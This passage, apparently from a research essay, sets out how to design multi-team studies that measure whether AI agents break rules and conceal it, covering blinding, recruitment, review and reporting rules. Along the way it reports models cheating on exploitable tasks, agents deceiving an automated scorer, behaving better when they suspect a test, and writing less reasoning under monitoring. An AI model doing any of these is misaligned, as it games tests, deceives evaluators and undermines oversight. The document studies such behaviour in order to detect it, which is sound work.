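The same model had appeared remarkably honest on most of a larger set of tests. It cheated about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for the next-best model. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws. The experiments took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. They still suggest that a model that rarely cheats on tests designed to catch cheating may cheat more often in other work.

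According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), a summary of a talk by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, earlier experiments also found that reducing models' awareness of being tested made covert harmful behaviour more common, and increasing it made such behaviour less common. OpenAI accepts that this awareness has influenced the results of some alignment tests.

A model that knows it is being tested can still behave badly. The agents that broke into Hugging Face knew that an automated scorer would assess them, and they tried hard to deceive it. Whether a test understates or overstates misbehavior may depend on what the model expects the test to reward. An agent that expects marks for good conduct may hide its cheating or avoid it, while one that expects marks only for solving the task may cheat more than it would for an ordinary user.

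Testers can read a model's reasoning for signs of suspicion, but this check is becoming less reliable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let people monitor models were weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote down no working when it solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the previous best model tested. OpenAI also found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

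The developers' own findings support UK AISI's on this point. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its predecessors, and OpenAI reported a marked decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. Companies have little incentive to exaggerate such a problem in their own products, so this agreement is fairly strong evidence. Reduced monitorability also limits re-analysis, since a second team can't find reasoning that the model never wrote down.

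## How to design a multi-team study of a safety question

Past multi-team safety tests often varied the tasks, the graders and the model's settings at once, which made disagreements hard to explain. A many-analyst study would give every team the same data. Suppose a developer has transcripts of one of its AI agents carrying out 2,000 tasks, and each transcript shows the agent's instructions, actions and written reasoning. A regulator wants to know whether the agent breaks a rule and hides it in more than 1% of such tasks.

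*Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies* (Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues, 2021) is the closest thing to a manual. The team recruited 50 specialists in research methods, and 48 of them rated ten recommended practices. All ten received strong support in the first round, but the specialists had already edited the draft, which made agreement likely. The guidance does not settle how many analysts a study needs, how to judge whether an analysis is valid or how to measure robustness. It covers research in general, so applying it to AI transcripts is a proposal, as are the example's numbers and every step below that has no named source.

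### Defining the estimand and the threshold

Suppose the agent breaks a rule in 200 of the 2,000 tasks and hides the violation in 30 of them. Those 30 are 1.5% of all tasks but 15% of violations. A newer version that breaks a rule in 40 tasks and hides it in 16 would look better on the first measure (0.8%) and much worse on the second (40%). The regulator in the example has chosen the share of all tasks, but someone deciding whether to trust the agent's own reports might prefer the share of violations.

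The organisers also have to define "hides". The agent might lie about a violation or just leave it out of its final report. Structured expert elicitation, which collects expert judgments by a set procedure, can help settle such points. In its best-known form, the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a three-round Delphi to compare 24 AI risks. They recruited 272 experts, 79% of whom completed all the rounds between September and November 2025. On average, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took further precautions. But a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm such as the global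 collapse of democracy. Two experts could therefore give the same probability while imagining very different events. A definition of hiding that combined lies with omissions would have the same weakness.

A variant called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) may suit this task better. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how experts make private estimates, discuss them and revise them privately, without having to agree. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) explains that the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous language and share evidence. In the example, a small panel could label 30 practice transcripts, discuss the ones they disagree about and label them again. Any remaining disagreements would show which parts of the definition need work.

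AI panels might find some ambiguities more cheaply. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) ran Delphi studies with language models in place of the experts. The panels' estimates of ransomware risk differed systematically from those of human experts. Lorenz and Fritz traced the gap to an ambiguity in the question, and the estimates became consistent after they clarified it.

The regulator should set the 1% threshold before anyone analyses the transcripts, because how much concealment is acceptable is a value judgment. The teams should only measure the rate of concealment. Saeri and colleagues draw a similar distinction between disagreement about who is vulnerable to a risk, which evidence could in principle settle, and disagreement about who is responsible for it, which is largely about values.

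### Sealing the data

Analysts may check their work more carefully when a result surprises them. In *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, Ferman and Finamor (2025) tested this on applicants for research jobs at the World Bank. The applicants analysed an invented trial of a teaching programme, in which a test score of 99 meant the score was missing. Applicants who treated 99 as a real score got a wrong result, and Ferman and Finamor randomly varied whether that result matched what earlier studies had led the applicants to expect. Applicants were almost 20% more likely to notice the mistake when the result was unexpected. A team that expects an agent to be honest might likewise recheck its code after finding a dishonesty rate of 3%, but not after finding 0.3%.

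Sealing the data means analysts make all their decisions before they see the results that matter. *A qualitative study of the barriers to using blinding*, which concerns animal experiments, compares this with publishing a detailed plan in advance, which it warns can stop analysts from adapting to unexpected features of the data. Agent transcripts have many such features. With sealed data, analysts can instead develop their methods on an altered version. *Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project* tested this approach in a project with 120 teams.

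In the example, each team could build its method on 200 practice transcripts. After every team had submitted its method, the organisers would release the 2,000 real transcripts mixed with 50 fabricated ones in which the agent hides a violation. The teams would know that some transcripts were fabricated but not how many, so they could not tell from their running totals whether the agent was above the threshold.

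*Data blinding for the nEDM experiment at PSI* describes how physicists measuring a property of the neutron did something similar by adding a false signal to their data. This mainly took staff time. The false signal also exposed a kind of mistake, confusing positive with negative, that nobody would have noticed otherwise because earlier measurements had always been indistinguishable from zero.

The 50 fabricated transcripts would provide a similar check, because a team that finds only 20 of them is probably missing real cases too. Finding all 50 would be less informative, because real concealment may be subtler than anything the organisers invent.

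### Whom to recruit, and how many

If every team expects a low rate of concealment, they will tend to overlook the same mistakes. The organisers should therefore recruit some teams that expect frequent concealment and some that expect almost none, and record each team's expectations before it sees any transcripts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used a suitable format with nine cybersecurity experts. For each quantity, they gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The developer would supply the transcripts but have no say in choosing the teams.

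The number of teams depends on the purpose. Aczel and colleagues advise that one extra analyst, or a handful, can be enough to check whether a conclusion holds, while measuring how much analysts vary takes many more. If the estimates are roughly normal, the relative error in their measured standard deviation is about

1/√(2(n − 1))

where n is the number of teams. That is 35% with five teams and 16% with 20.

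Teams can also catch flaws in the study itself, such as a logging fault that deleted some of the agent's actions. The table shows the probability that every team misses such a flaw. In both columns, the average team has a 40% chance of finding it.

| Number of teams | Each team has an independent 40% chance | 20% of flaws are invisible to everyone, and each team has a 50% chance of finding any other |
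|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 8% | 22.5% |
| 20 | Less than 0.01% | 20% |

Suppose each team has a 60% chance of missing a given flaw. If five teams miss flaws independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If instead 20% of flaws are invisible to every team, and each team independently has a 50% chance of missing any other flaw, the chance is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5⁵, or 22.5%. Adding 15 similar teams would lower that only to about 20%, so the organisers would do better to recruit a team with different skills or to collect a second set of records by another method.

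### Separate analysis and blind review

Aczel and colleagues recommend that teams not discuss their analyses until all of them have submitted a first report. The organisers should not reveal which methods or conclusions they prefer, and if they answer one team's question, they should send the answer to every team. Each team should give a single main estimate, because several estimates from one team are not independent.

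Each team should submit a list of the transcripts it flagged as well as a percentage. Two teams could each report 20 cases and have none in common. The overlap between the lists also helps estimate how many cases both teams missed. If one team finds 30 genuine cases, another finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists, they have found 36 between them. If they searched independently, the estimated total is 30 × 24 / 18 = 40. The true total is probably higher, because both teams are likely to find the obvious cases.

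When the behaviour is rare, even a few false alarms can inflate a team's estimate. Suppose the agent hides a violation in 20 of the 2,000 tasks, and a team's method finds all 20 but also wrongly flags 1% of the other 1,980. The team would report about 40 cases, a rate of 2% when the true rate is 1%. Someone therefore needs to read each flagged transcript.

Reviewers would then judge each team's method without seeing the team's name or estimate, so that they could not reject an analysis because they disliked the answer. Aczel and colleagues advise organisers to rerun every team's code. If organisers leave out an analysis because of a major error, they should publish the reason and the omitted result.

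AI reviewers should not run on the same model as the analysts they judge. Bertran and colleagues ran their auditor on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of their four analyst models. The auditor rejected 18% of that model's runs and between 26% and 48% of the runs by each of the other three. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have done better work, but the design can't rule out that the auditor favoured its own model.

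AI reviewers have been useful for checking code. In the system that Gao and Xiao applied to ten papers, no agent checked its own work. The reviewing agents found five faults serious enough to make results untrustworthy and about 40 other major ones. Before the human review, a reviewing agent caught an invalid procedure that another agent had labelled as a randomisation test.

### Disclosure and revision

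After the teams submit their first reports, they can learn from one another. Aczel and colleagues warn that analysts may lose confidence in their own work when they see a more senior analyst's work. They suggest first showing teams one another's methods without names or results. AI agents should probably not see one another's reports at all, since they tend to copy each other.

In the example, the organisers could circulate every transcript that some teams flagged and others did not, without saying who had flagged it. If a team that did not flag a transcript now agrees that the agent hid a violation, it had missed the case. If it still disagrees, it understands the definition differently from the teams that flagged the transcript. The organisers would then publish each team's first and revised estimates, with the reasons for any change.

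### A reporting rule fixed in advance

Organisers who choose the rule for judging robustness after seeing the results can also choose the conclusion. Aczel and colleagues re-analysed 100 published claims, and between 34 and 80 counted as robust, depending on the rule.

Saeri and colleagues counted ratings on a five-point scale as consensus only if at least 90% of experts were within one point of the median and more than 60% chose the median itself. The experts reached consensus 81% of the time when the median rating was "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% when it was "moderately vulnerable". The researchers did not apply such a rule to probabilities because it would have hidden the experts' uncertainty. Counting votes would also mislead in the example, because estimates of 0.9% and 1.1% are almost the same but fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

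A better rule would use the median estimate and an interval that includes both sampling error and non-standard error. Suppose the median is 1.8%, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points and the teams' estimates have a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about 1.2% to 2.4%, entirely above the 1% threshold. The combined error is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 points, which widens the interval to about 0.8% to 2.8%. Another competent team with another sample could plausibly have found a rate below the threshold.

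Five teams are too few to estimate the 0.4 precisely enough for this purpose. One standard error either way gives a range of about 0.26 to 0.54. At 0.26, the interval would start just above 1% and the conclusion would change. With 20 teams, the range is about 0.34 to 0.46, and the interval includes 1% for every value in that range.

The organisers could commit to these verdicts before releasing the transcripts:

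| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The whole interval is above 1%, or independently confirmed cases alone put the rate above 1% | Above the threshold |
| The whole interval is below 1%, the median team found at least 40 of the 50 fabricated cases, and no alarm is unresolved | Below the threshold on these tasks |
| Anything else | Unresolved |

The verdict "below" has extra conditions because teams can easily report a low rate by failing to find the cases.

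### When one team's alarm should outweigh the majority

Majority voting is a poor way to detect a flaw that most teams miss. If each of five teams has an independent 40% chance of finding the flaw, at least three will find it only 32% of the time, which is worse than relying on one team. At least one team will find it 92% of the time. But if each team also has a 10% chance of raising a false alarm, at least one will do so 41% of the time. Organizers should therefore check a flaw that only one team reports before accepting it.

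In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) had six AI analysts look for analytic choices that could overturn the findings of 20 papers based on a US cancer registry. The analysts raised serious alarms about 55 of 579 findings, and 41 of those 55 were each flagged by only one analyst. A rule that required two analysts to agree would have discarded about three quarters of the alarms.

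However, most of the alarms may have been false. A co-author with medical expertise examined ten and concluded that nine did not show that a defensible alternative analysis would change the result in an important way. In one of these, an AI analyst had selected bone cancers differently, which added 3,974 records and reversed a conclusion about survival. The expert thought the original selection was probably more defensible. The tenth alarm needed further review. It concerned a paper with two flagged findings, each flagged by at least two analysts. Repeated alarms may therefore deserve priority, but this is only one case.

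Checking an alarm raised by only one team can be worthwhile even if few such alarms are real. If one in ten is real, a check is worthwhile whenever missing a real problem would be more than ten times as bad as spending the effort on a check.

An alarming result deserves the most weight when other people can verify it. Suppose four teams each find about ten cases of concealment, or 0.5%, and a fifth finds 45. If independent readers who don't know which team flagged each case confirm 40 of the 45, the rate in these transcripts is at least 2%, with a 95% interval of about 1.4% to 2.6%, and the four lower estimates no longer matter. If the readers confirm only 12, their check doesn't support the fifth team's higher estimate. If a team reports a higher percentage without identifying any transcripts, its result should count as one estimate among five.

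### Dividing the work between people and AI agents

AI agents can read all 2,000 transcripts, rerun every team's code and try alternative methods. In the cancer study, an AI agent reproduced 77% of 2,190 specific claims. Liu and colleagues attributed 60% of the 420 failures to problems with the data, such as records that were no longer available, and 11% to the agent's mistakes.

People should write the definition, judge the flagged transcripts and decide what the result means. They should also read a random sample of the transcripts that no agent flagged, since the agents may all miss the same cases. If people read 300 of these and find no concealment, the rate among unflagged transcripts could be as high as 1%, because at that rate a sample of 300 would contain no cases about 5% of the time. Lowering that limit to 0.5% would take about 600 transcripts, or 300 hours at half an hour each.

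The organisers should measure the spread between analysts instead of relying on the uncertainty ranges that AI agents report. Lorenz and Fritz asked AI panels to predict how well AI agents had done on three cybersecurity benchmarks. The two leading models' predictions were fairly accurate, with average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. But the ranges that panellists considered plausible contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The organisers should also exclude the model under investigation, and others from the same developer, from analysing or reviewing the transcripts.

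### Costs

A three-round Delphi study with human participants typically takes three to four months, according to Lorenz and Fritz. By then, the developer may have replaced the agent being studied. As a compromise, a few teams could give a provisional answer before release, and a larger group could study the question afterward, with the power to reopen the release decision.

Confidential transcripts limit who can take part. Aczel and colleagues suggest giving analysts simulated data, then running their code on the real data. This protects users' privacy, but it works badly when analysts need to read what the agent wrote. The teams could instead work on secure premises, though the group would be smaller and probably less varied.

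Publication can also be dangerous, because a transcript may show how to break into a computer system, and a detailed account of how the teams detected concealment could help a developer or a future model avoid detection. Under the 2021 guidance, organisers should publish the code and results of every analysis that a team has not withdrawn. Organisers of a safety study could instead publish only the estimates and the reporting rule, and leave the rest with a government institute that gives vetted reviewers access.

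The least obvious risk is false reassurance. If 20 teams agree that the violation rate is below 1%, many readers will conclude that the agent is honest. But the teams could reach the same result if the agent behaved well because it suspected a test, or if it left no trace of its violations. Whoever announces the result should therefore specify the version of the agent and the kinds of task, and report how many of the fabricated cases the teams missed.

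### Questions that suit the design

A multi-team study works best when the data already exist, the organisers can define the quantity precisely, and competent analysts might still disagree about it. Good questions include whether a new version of an agent leaks personal data more often than the old one, and what caused a past incident, if the logs are reasonably complete. The study is only worth running if the answer could change a decision.

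Having many teams analyse the same transcripts is a poor way to find out whether a model can do something dangerous at all. One verified demonstration would settle that, so several teams should test the model separately instead of analysing the same failed attempts. New tests are also the right response when people doubt the transcripts themselves. During a live incident, the developer has to contain the agent without waiting for 20 reports.

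The multi-team design also doesn't suit questions that no dataset can settle, such as the chance of a catastrophe this century. A Delphi study may not settle them either. Saeri and colleagues found that experts differed most about the probability of the worst outcomes, and they say the Delphi method "exposes rather than resolves" these disagreements.
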